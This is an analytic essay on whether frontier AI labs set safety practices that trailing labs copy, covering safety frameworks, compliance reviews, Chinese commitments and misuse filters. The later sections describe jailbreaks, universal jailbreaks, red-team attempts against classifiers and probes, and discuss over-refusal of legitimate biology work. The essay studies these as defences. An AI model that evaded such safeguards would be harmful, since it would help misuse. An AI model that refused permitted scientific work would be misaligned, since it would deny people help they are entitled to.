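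The table therefore can't show what the governments would have asked for if no lab had written a framework. They would probably have asked for something similar, since Britain had already done so before Bletchley. But persuading sixteen companies to promise to halt development in extreme cases would have been harder if three well-known developers had not already accepted similar terms. Their example probably also made the promise more specific. To have that influence, the developers had to be credible and train large models, but there is no sign that one of them had to be the leading lab.

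The deadline explains the two companies that published in the summer of 2024 less well. Naver, a South Korean company, published 27 days after the summit in its own country and nearly eight months before the deadline, so it had probably started work before it signed. Magic, which builds coding models, was not yet on the official list of signatories when it published in July, so it had no commitment to meet. Its policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and biological weapons, much the same dangers as the three earlier frameworks. Of the nine companies, Magic seems the most likely to have simply copied a practice it thought was good, though it could have copied METR's template just as easily as Anthropic's policy.

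DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, had not signed the Seoul commitments by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), and neither was on METR's list the following month. All twelve companies on that list had signed by then. This is some evidence that signing made a difference, but companies chose whether to sign, and those already willing to write a framework had less reason to refuse.

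### Signatories that published nothing

Twelve of the twenty signatories kept the basic promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing rules without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, so METR does not count either company among the twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also finds that eight signatories had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones.

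Sources disagree about whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 that the company had published one and was putting it into practice. The disagreement may be about what counts as a framework, a question that also arises for IBM and Samsung.

In February 2025, The Midas Project checked the original sixteen signatories against all eight commitments, a stricter test than whether they had published a framework, and found that ten fell short. These included Meta, which had published on time, and xAI, whose framework was still a draft.

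Companies closer to the frontier were more likely to publish a framework. Nearly all the strongest Western developers did, and most of those that didn't had weaker models. Location does not explain who published, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both from the United Arab Emirates and only G42 wrote a framework. Some of the weaker companies may have decided that a promise about frontier AI did not apply to them. They did have a text to start from, because METR had drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers. But Naver, G42 and Magic published even though they weren't among the strongest developers either.

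Companies that broke the promise and published nothing faced few consequences, mainly bad marks from watchdog groups. Mistral, a French company, missed the deadline even though it was set for a summit in Paris. By then the summit's organisers had changed their priorities. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the meeting as a shift from safety to the adoption of AI, and Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, reports that this disappointed some civil society groups.

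Earlier pledges had similar results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the safety promises they made to the American government starting in July 2023. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their model weights, and those that signed first did better than those that signed later. This suggests pledges partly identify the companies that were going to behave well anyway.

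This can't fully explain what happened after Seoul, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published safety frameworks only after signing. A public promise with a date seems to work on companies that are willing to adopt a practice but in no hurry. These are mostly large companies with a reputation to protect, and a missed deadline would embarrass them. A company that doesn't expect anyone important to notice a missed deadline can sign, enjoy the good publicity and do nothing.

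It is less clear how much the companies that published frameworks changed their conduct. The Future of Life Institute rated only Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs by November 2025, and it relied on the companies' own survey answers. It couldn't tell how far Meta and Google DeepMind had got. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names three developers that put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. They were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three that already had frameworks before Seoul. They also had some of the most capable models, so the later adopters' models may not yet have been capable enough for their own frameworks to require anything.

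### Why it took Meta 17 months

Critics of the race to the top point to Meta, which published its framework sixteen and a half months after Anthropic. They argue that competition may make some labs safer but doesn't ensure that every lab is safe enough, and that one careless lab with a capable model could cause a catastrophe. In their view, a process that takes that long to reach one of the largest developers, and never reaches others, leaves too many gaps.

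Meta is an especially difficult case because it was giving its models away. At Seoul, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the company had launched Llama 3, its "latest state-of-the-art open source model", since the Bletchley summit. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer control how people modify or use the model, so a framework written afterwards comes too late for it. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If that gap holds, dangerous abilities could reach the public well before a safety practice that takes 17 months to spread has reached other labs.

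The 17-month delay looks even worse given the pace of progress. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so the leading model could change around ten times in 17 months. At the rate Epoch measured up to 2026, progress over that period would amount to about 19 points on the index, more than the 12 points that separated OpenAI from xAI in mid-2026.

The best reply is that the delay did little harm and that competition was never supposed to spread the frameworks by itself. The frameworks were mostly about abilities that models did not yet have. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, about three months after Meta published its framework. Anthropic had also hoped that voluntary policies would feed into industry standards and laws, so the early adopters' role was to give governments something to ask of every other lab. On that view, Meta's delay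 should be counted from the Seoul summit, which makes it eight and a half months.

This reply is a good defence of what happened in 2024, but it won't work for later practices. Models now reach the dangerous levels that the frameworks describe, and a rival a few months behind may reach them before it has adopted the safeguards. The reply also undermines much of the case for staying at the frontier. If governments have to get the slower companies to join, a safety-minded lab mainly needs to write a policy that governments can use and show that a serious developer will accept it, as Anthropic did in 2023 without being in the lead.

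The critics may even be giving the race to the top too much credit. They count Meta as copying Anthropic slowly, but Meta published its framework a week before a government deadline, and there is no way to know how long it would have taken without one. Alibaba faced no such deadline. More than two years after Anthropic published its framework, Alibaba had published none that METR recognised, though by mid-2026 its best model was only about seven months behind the leader.

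## Labs behind the frontier and whether others copied them

There is no clear case of a leading lab adopting a safety practice that started at a developer well behind it. Anthropic's 2023 policy doesn't count, because Anthropic was still near the frontier when it published the policy, though only just. METR had the idea for the policy first, but it doesn't build models. The remaining candidates are the developers in China and the companies further back that wrote their own frameworks, such as Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon.

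This is evidence that influence requires a strong model only if these companies had something worth copying. If their frameworks were just less detailed versions of Anthropic's, the leading labs had no reason to copy them.

### How the frameworks compare

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, made the most detailed comparison. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on METR's list against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

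- Identification is about which dangers a company looks for, and whether it works out how they could lead to harm.
- Analysis is about how much risk the company will accept and how it would measure that risk.
- Treatment is about safeguards, security and continued testing.
- Governance is about who decides, who can object and who checks.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one where it had almost no room for improvement. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may"). One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

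| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
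| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of every company combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row shows a hypothetical company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so every company was leaving many of its rivals' ideas unused.

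Stelling and colleagues count the first five companies in the table as the frontier. Those five average about 25% overall, against 15% for the other seven. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the gap. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI average 19%, and G42 scores higher than each of them.

The frontier companies did not consistently do better on governance. The median was 16% for the five frontier companies and 21% for the other seven. G42 ranked second, behind Anthropic.

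G42's result needs some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then graded it. The study discloses this, but a framework SaferAI helped draft was likely to score well on SaferAI's own criteria. The scores also measure what companies wrote, whether or not they followed it. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a safety report. And a company can earn marks for setting a threshold too high to catch anything. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

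### Where a trailing company did best

A company outside the frontier five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The top score was above 25% on twelve of these, but leading on the other four means little because the top score was 25% or less.

| Criterion | Best trailing company | Best of the frontier five |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the most severe and likely risks first | Cohere, 75% | 25% |
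| Sets a security goal for each capability level | G42, 90% | 75% |
| Describes its security measures precisely | Amazon, 90% | 50% |
| Shows that those measures are sufficient | Amazon, 50% | 25% |
| Names an owner for each risk | Microsoft, 75% | 50% |
| Has a risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | 25% |
| Has procedures for incidents | NVIDIA, 75% | 50% |
| Has a central team for managing risk | NVIDIA, 50% | 0% |
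| Uses internal auditors | Microsoft, 50% | 25% |
| Uses external auditors | G42, 90% | 75% |
| Builds awareness of risk into daily work | NVIDIA, 75% | 50% |
| Explains its governance to the public | Microsoft, 90% | 75% |

Eight of the twelve are about governance. G42 put its general counsel, its head of technology risk and two officials responsible for AI on a Frontier AI Governance Board. Microsoft gave named senior executives authority over particular risks, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. Amazon wrote nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards it uses.

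The trailing companies did have practices worth copying, but they had invented few of them. As Stelling and colleagues point out, banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and Amazon's security comes from its cloud business. If OpenAI set up a risk committee of managers next year, it would be hard to attribute that to G42's influence.

A more cynical reading is that a company whose models aren't dangerous yet can promise more because it doesn't expect to have to keep its promises soon. The study raises this possibility and can't rule it out.

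### What they borrowed and what was new

In other respects, the trailing companies mostly followed the leaders. Naver promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance rose sixfold, a month after Google DeepMind announced almost the same schedule. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" differ by one word from Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in 2023, and retests them at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had included a similar six-month rule since October 2024. G42 sorts its safeguards into numbered levels, four for controls on use and four for security, in a system that closely resembles Anthropic's. SaferAI and METR helped G42 write its framework, so the resemblance may come from METR's advice.

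Stelling and colleagues gave Naver's framework 90% for how often the company would test, and Google DeepMind's 10%. Naver had kept a firm schedule that, in their judgement, was no longer in the latest framework from Google DeepMind, the company it had followed.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, wrote a framework for harms that its customers might meet, such as malware, insecure code, illegal discrimination and child sexual exploitation. It declined to cover nuclear weapons or self-replicating AI because it thought the research on those risks was too immature. NVIDIA also included large-scale discrimination in its framework. Covering such harms was probably the most distinctive idea to come from labs behind the frontier, but the leading labs didn't adopt it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), only a minority of frameworks cover them. When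 developers extended their frameworks in 2025, they added manipulation, misaligned models and autonomous replication instead.

Magic may have had slightly more influence. Its July 2024 policy relied heavily on benchmark scores to judge when a model was becoming dangerous. METR notes that most companies don't do this but xAI does. xAI drafted its framework seven months after Magic's policy, so it could have borrowed the idea. But there is no evidence that anyone at xAI had read Magic's policy, and Anthropic had already set a numerical pass mark for autonomous replication in 2023. If xAI did copy Magic, it dropped the draft's specific thresholds from the final version of its framework in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's limits on tests of cyberattack skills.

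The best candidate for copying involves two frontier labs, Meta and OpenAI. According to Stelling and colleagues, both have criteria for deciding which risks belong in a framework, including that the harm should be "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta published its framework in February 2025, and OpenAI revised its own that April. The phrases are unusual enough to make coincidence unlikely, though the two companies may have had a common source. Even if OpenAI did copy Meta, this would show only that a lab can influence the leader without being in the lead, not that a lab well behind can do so.

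Mistral published no framework for other labs to copy. By December 2025 it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, along with Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Outside reviews of compliance

Anthropic, a frontier lab, and G42, a trailing one, can be compared fairly directly because both promised to let an outsider check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes this kind of check from a review of whether a framework is good enough. A company with weak rules could easily pass a compliance review.

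G42 announced internal audits and annual external reviews when it launched its framework on 6 February 2025. Anthropic committed to a third-party review roughly once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers would check whether Anthropic had run its tests on time and sent the reports to the right people, but not whether its safeguards worked.

Anthropic probably made the promise first. An update to its policy took effect on 15 October 2024, nearly four months before G42's framework, and the company presented the update as strengthening internal governance and external input. If the promise only entered the policy with the revisions of March or May 2025, G42 made it first by a couple of months or so.

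METR's 2023 proposal already included outside checks, and METR advised both Anthropic and G42. It is more likely that each company took the practice from METR, or from the researchers around it, than that one copied the other.

A compliance review can find real lapses, though they are sometimes small. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* says that when the company first reviewed its own compliance, it found that it had completed one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to note changes to other tests. An outside reviewer would be more credible, since a company can choose which of its own mistakes to announce.

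Hardly any other lab copied the commitment to compliance reviews. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues could name only Anthropic and G42, and these were still the only two with firm commitments when SaferAI scored the frameworks. OpenAI promised outside audits of its security and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but no check on whether it was following its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentioned outside expertise without committing to an audit.

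Cost is one possible reason. Homewood and colleagues list fees, staff time and lawyers, and note that some of these costs are the same however small the review, which is hardest on small companies. They also describe the risk of leaks. An insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into customer data at Capital One, an American bank. But OpenAI and Google can afford a reviewer more easily than almost any other company, and OpenAI was already willing to let auditors examine its security, which is among the most sensitive things it has. A better explanation seems to be that the companies don't want someone else to announce that they broke their own rules.

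G42 and Anthropic made much the same promise, and neither attracted followers, although Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had topped Epoch AI's index as recently as June 2024. At least for this practice, being near the frontier made no visible difference, so G42's failure doesn't prove that nobody copies a lab with weak models. Anthropic has continued with outside scrutiny. Its rewritten policy of February 2026 and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both have a section on external review of its risk reports.

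### Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed AI Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the country's industry ministry, published them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes them as similar to the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to build ways of managing risk, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout a system's development and use. DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, signed these.

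Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, went further by publishing a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. The framework sets red lines for outcomes that a developer must never allow, and yellow lines that give early warning and signal that stronger safeguards are needed. The yellow lines work much like the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Concordia AI has since produced a second version of the framework.

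Western influence and Chinese authority are hard to separate in the 2024 commitments, but the ideas seem to have come largely from abroad and the pressure to sign largely from within China. The commitments came seven months after Seoul and asked for similar things, so the drafters had very likely read the Seoul text, which itself drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies, however, signed a domestic document from a government institute. The best evidence that this mattered is that DeepSeek signed it but had not signed the international version, which had been available earlier.

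This pressure produced signatures but not company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found no frameworks from DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax, and sources disagree about whether Zhipu has one. The most detailed Chinese framework came from a research institute and a consultancy, while the country's strongest commercial developers had published nothing comparable.

People who don't work for the leading labs have carried many of these ideas between countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with "capability thresholds set in advance", where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as two of the SaferAI study's authors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who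 worked on the 2023 review of companies' answers to the British government, co-led the programme behind the report. The World Internet Conference says the conclusions don't represent the position of any institution or country, so the report doesn't commit any company to anything. Still, a central idea from METR's 2023 proposal has reached people at several large Chinese developers without an American lab having to pass it on directly.

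There is no sign that any Western lab borrowed from the Chinese documents. The lack of acknowledgements is weak evidence, since an American company might prefer not to credit a Chinese one. But the Chinese texts came late and resemble what the leading labs already had, so there was less to borrow.

### Why the leaders copied so little

Lack of opportunity can't explain why the frontier labs didn't copy those behind them, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks after the rush of publications in February 2025. In September 2025, seven months after G42 specified who sat on its board, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with a vague reference to an "appropriate governance function".

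Small labs may get less attention, which would help explain why people rarely discuss Magic's and Naver's policies. That explanation doesn't work for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, or Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, because OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly knew what their own investors had published. Microsoft scored 75% for naming who owns each risk and 50% for internal audit, while OpenAI scored 10% and 0%. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures overall, against Anthropic's 40%, though Anthropic runs models on Amazon's servers and may well use Amazon's security without writing it into its policy.

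A simpler explanation, which fits most of the evidence, is that the trailing companies had little new to offer. They took their thresholds and testing schedules from the leaders, their governance from older industries and their idea of outside review from METR. Their other practices, such as Cohere's attention to everyday harms, did not address what the leaders were worried about.

The trailing labs' poor record is weak evidence that influence requires a strong model, because labs that mostly repeat what others have said won't be copied much, however good their models are. An original and useful practice from a lab far behind the frontier would be a better test, but so far there hasn't been one.

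Weak models are a more serious handicap with safeguards against misuse. A company can try out a risk committee or hire an auditor without having a dangerous model, so weak models can't explain why the leaders ignored those practices. But it needs a dangerous model to show that a filter can block help with a biological weapon without annoying legitimate scientists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40% for controls on use, and no trailing company scored more than 30%. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard, such as a limit on how often users can trick a model past its safeguards, so even the leaders had not yet written down much that another lab could copy.

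## Safeguards for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, 2025 to 2026

The first lab whose model could help someone build a biological weapon has to choose safeguards before its rivals do, and they may follow its example. If having a strong model gives a lab influence over any safety practice, that practice is most likely to be safeguards against misuse.

Labs faced that decision over biology in 2025 and over hacking in 2026. They mainly blocked dangerous answers for biology, while for hacking they also limited who could use the most dangerous capabilities.

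### How the filters work and what they cost

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people find tricks, called jailbreaks, that get a model to answer anyway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Claude's training stopped only 14% of a set of advanced jailbreaks.

Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into harmful and harmless. One checks what the user asks, another checks what Claude answers, and either can block the exchange. To train them, Anthropic wrote rules about what Claude may discuss and generated artificial examples from those rules. Under the rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

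With the classifiers on, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7% and led to the refusal of an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, which was not a statistically significant increase. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on many different questions. Universal jailbreaks are the main worry because building a weapon requires answers to many questions.

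In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a two-stage system that uses much less compute than the earlier version. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that runs on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier checks the question and answer together to determine whether to block the exchange, so a false alarm from the probe doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

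The new system increased computation by about 1%. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break it, finding one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the accompanying paper, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. These are Anthropic's own figures, and determined attackers may keep trying for longer than paid testers.

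Several other labs started copying Anthropic in 2025, when doing so still added almost a quarter to computing costs. A rival could reasonably have objected to that increase, but not to the 1% it fell to in January 2026. The timing suggests that cost was not what had stopped these labs from copying Anthropic earlier.

### The order in which labs adopted filters for biology

Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). The protections combined classifiers with tighter security for the model's weights. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them and that it might remove them if it did not. Anthropic began preparing the protections when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't require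 them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

OpenAI had started using a monitor about five weeks earlier that could block answers about biological and chemical threats. It described the monitor in the April 2025 system card (the safety report released with a new model) for o3 and o4-mini. Testers had spent about a thousand hours getting the models to produce 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but four of these conversations, or 98.7%. OpenAI noted that real attackers would try something else after being blocked, and that it relied on human reviewers to deal with them.

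| When | Lab | Safeguard | The lab's view of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Monitor that can block answers from o3 and o4-mini | Below "High" risk, but close |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the danger |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | Two-stage monitor on all ChatGPT agent traffic | "High" risk, as a precaution |
| By late summer 2025 | Google DeepMind | Classifiers, with few details | Some help at some stages of an attack |
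| By late summer 2025 | xAI | Filters, with few details | Possibly dangerous |

ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, was the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating soon after.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post from AI Lab Watch, reports that until three months earlier, AI companies had said their models lacked dangerous abilities. By the time of the post, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their best models might have these abilities, but that safeguards made the models safe to release.

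Meta was not one of the four, or one of the three developers that Bengio and colleagues named in late 2025 as having strengthened their protections because of biological risks.

The practice spread to four labs within a few months, far faster than safety frameworks did. Anthropic attracted the most attention for it but wasn't the leading lab, since none of its models topped Epoch AI's index in 2025. It was the first to decide that its evidence was worrying enough to trigger the protections in its framework. Such a decision takes good tests and cautious management as well as a strong model. Anthropic wasn't clearly the first to build a dangerous model, because neither it nor OpenAI could say for certain that its own model was dangerous.

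### What the later labs took from Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic counted these filters as a success for its policy. It wrote that some companies had built biological classifiers "in a similar vein to our ASL-3 defenses" and cited the GPT-5 system card as its example.

OpenAI is a poor example of a lab adopting safeguards because Anthropic did. It was already blocking biological answers before Anthropic activated ASL-3, using a monitor similar to one it had used for image generation. It announced further safeguards in June 2025 in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. It rated ChatGPT agent "High" eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, which is very little time to design and test safeguards from scratch. In the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI traced the work back more than a year and presented it as a requirement of its own Preparedness Framework.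 The card does not cite Anthropic's classifiers.

OpenAI's staff had probably read about Anthropic's classifier method, which Anthropic published early in 2025, but the designs don't show whether either company copied the other. ChatGPT agent used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, then passed them to a slower reasoning model that decided whether the user could see the answer. Anthropic published its own two-stage system six months later, so one could as easily argue that Anthropic copied OpenAI. Engineers had also been using the two-stage approach in other fields since at least 2001.

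Anthropic may have affected OpenAI's judgement more than its engineering. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices, but rated them below "High". In July, it rated ChatGPT agent "High" without definitive evidence. In one of its tests, people without a biology background scored about six points higher with ChatGPT agent on one quiz about a dangerous biological agent, and about one point lower on another quiz. These results gave little reason for alarm, though the test could only detect a large effect. OpenAI explained that each improvement had looked minor but that together they might have brought the model past the threshold. That is a good reason, but the decision was probably easier to make after Anthropic had taken the same precaution and kept selling its product.

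Google offers clearer evidence that Anthropic's research reached a rival. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's work as evidence that probes are a promising safeguard that needs little compute, and compare their own probes with one of Anthropic's. They found that existing probes failed on very long inputs, where thousands of harmless words can surround a harmful passage. They designed new probes that focus on the most suspicious part of the text instead of averaging over all of it. They then combined a probe with a larger model that handled only the uncertain cases. This combination missed fewer attacks than the larger model alone, while using the larger model less than 10% of the time. Google DeepMind has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini.

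Anthropic's results may have encouraged Google to use probes, but its new designs built on probes from other researchers, and the simplest kind dates from 2016. Google also used its probes against hacking, whereas Anthropic's classifiers were for weapons. AI Lab Watch complained that Google had published almost nothing about its biological filters, so outsiders can't tell where their design came from.

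xAI's filters look like a cheaper version of the same practice. It wrote xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) under its own Risk Management Framework. By November 2025, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), it was filtering requests about biological and chemical weapons alongside self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The company described filters on what users ask, but not on what the model answers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that its filter stopped almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, and that the company was still exploring real-time monitoring. On a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, the model broke the rules 30% of the time.

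AI Lab Watch found in 2025 that xAI's model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent, though it acknowledged that xAI might have intended its filters to be narrow. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since argued that refusing routine biological work is as serious a risk as helping a malicious user. Overly strict filters do hinder scientists. OpenAI tuned its monitor to catch as much as possible, and about 35% of what the monitor flagged in a deliberately difficult set of examples was harmless. But setting an example does not ensure that other labs will follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published detailed descriptions of stronger systems, and xAI was still free to run a weaker one.

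The other half of ASL-3, protecting the weights from theft, is harder to trace. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. The most distinctive was a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it hard to copy out a file as large as a frontier model unnoticed. Two months later, OpenAI also listed controls on outgoing data but gave no details. AI Lab Watch judged that Google DeepMind's security was too weak for the risk and that xAI's claims were very implausible. It also criticised Anthropic for excluding many insiders from its security standard just before the company had to meet that standard.

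### Restricted access to hacking abilities

Filters are less precise against hacking. Kramár and colleagues explain that an attacker's request looks very much like one from someone defending a network. A strict filter would block the people who fix security holes along with those who exploit them. Labs have therefore tried to vet users as well as requests.

OpenAI planned to offer trusted access in biology first. In July 2025 it said it was building a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers that other users could not get. The model would still refuse to help anyone make a weapon. OpenAI later offered its GPT-Rosalind model to public health and biodefence teams on similar terms, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

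In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a trusted-access scheme for security work alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's launch was the first the company treated as "High" for hacking, again as a precaution.

In April, Anthropic went further by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and releasing it to selected partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. It then gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, to search their own systems and open-source code for weaknesses. It later announced that it would add about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply to use certain models for legitimate work that its safeguards would otherwise block.

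In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, its highest risk level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It began a general rollout two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). At the end of the month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, also with restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

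OpenAI has the best claim to having set the pattern of giving vetted users more access than the public. It planned such a scheme for biology nine months before Glasswing and had one for hacking two months before. Its limits on Astra are much closer to that approach than to Anthropic's. OpenAI sold Astra widely and held back some of its abilities, whereas Anthropic held back its whole model. Anthropic's verification programme also resembles OpenAI's scheme.

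Google's announcement is the most likely copy of Glasswing, since it restricted access to an entire model after Anthropic had done so. But labs also restrict first releases when they are short of chips or want to find faults before a wider launch, so the restriction alone doesn't show that Google was worried about hacking, let alone that it was following Anthropic.

The order of events fits several labs meeting the same problem better than it fits the others following a single leader. Their first responses differed. Google reported in January 2026 that it had put probes against hacking into Gemini, OpenAI opened its scheme in February, and Anthropic held back a model in April. Their models were improving at roughly the same time, and all three already had frameworks that named cyberattacks or cyber misuse as a danger. This shared technical cause would have pushed the labs to act even if they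 had never read each other's announcements.

### Whether a lab six months behind could have done the same

A lab six months behind the leader could almost certainly have built the biological filters. Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 protections while its best model didn't need them, and OpenAI ran its first monitor on models it rated below "High". Kramár and colleagues did most of their work on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Google's best. A lab can train the classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules, so it can start before its model becomes dangerous.

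Even a lab further behind the frontier can run a filter. By mid-2026 xAI was ten or eleven months behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index and had been filtering biological requests for about a year. If its safeguards were poor, a lack of money or willingness seems a more likely reason than the quality of its model.

A trailing lab would have had more difficulty proving that its filter worked. A weaker model has less dangerous knowledge to block and attracts fewer skilled attackers, and a company with few customers can't show that millions of people will tolerate occasional mistaken refusals.

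But six months is a short gap, and a model that far behind the frontier in 2025 would still have contained a good deal of biological knowledge. A lab with such a model could have hired experts to attack its filter, as OpenAI did with 16 testers who had relevant doctorates, or asked outside organizations for help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that builds no frontier models, found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. FAR.AI, another outside tester, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours.

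All four companies in the table began filtering biological requests within about six months of each other. A lab six months behind that waited until its own model became dangerous would have been too late to influence the leading labs' choice of safeguards. To have influence, it would have had to publish a good design before they chose, which a university could also have done.

Withholding a model provides a much stronger argument for being in the lead than anything in the history of the biological filters. Glasswing gives defenders a head start only while nobody else sells a model with similar abilities. If a lab six months behind had held back an equivalent of Mythos Preview, attackers could have used a competitor's product, and the lab would have lost sales without protecting anyone. But this argument is about how much good one lab's restraint does, not whether other labs imitate it. Rivals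 could still sell their models even if the lab with the strongest hacking capabilities responsibly withheld its own.

### Open-weight models

None of these measures works once a developer publishes its model's weights. A classifier runs on the developer's computers, between the model and the user, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Trusted access also fails, because the developer no longer decides who can use the model.

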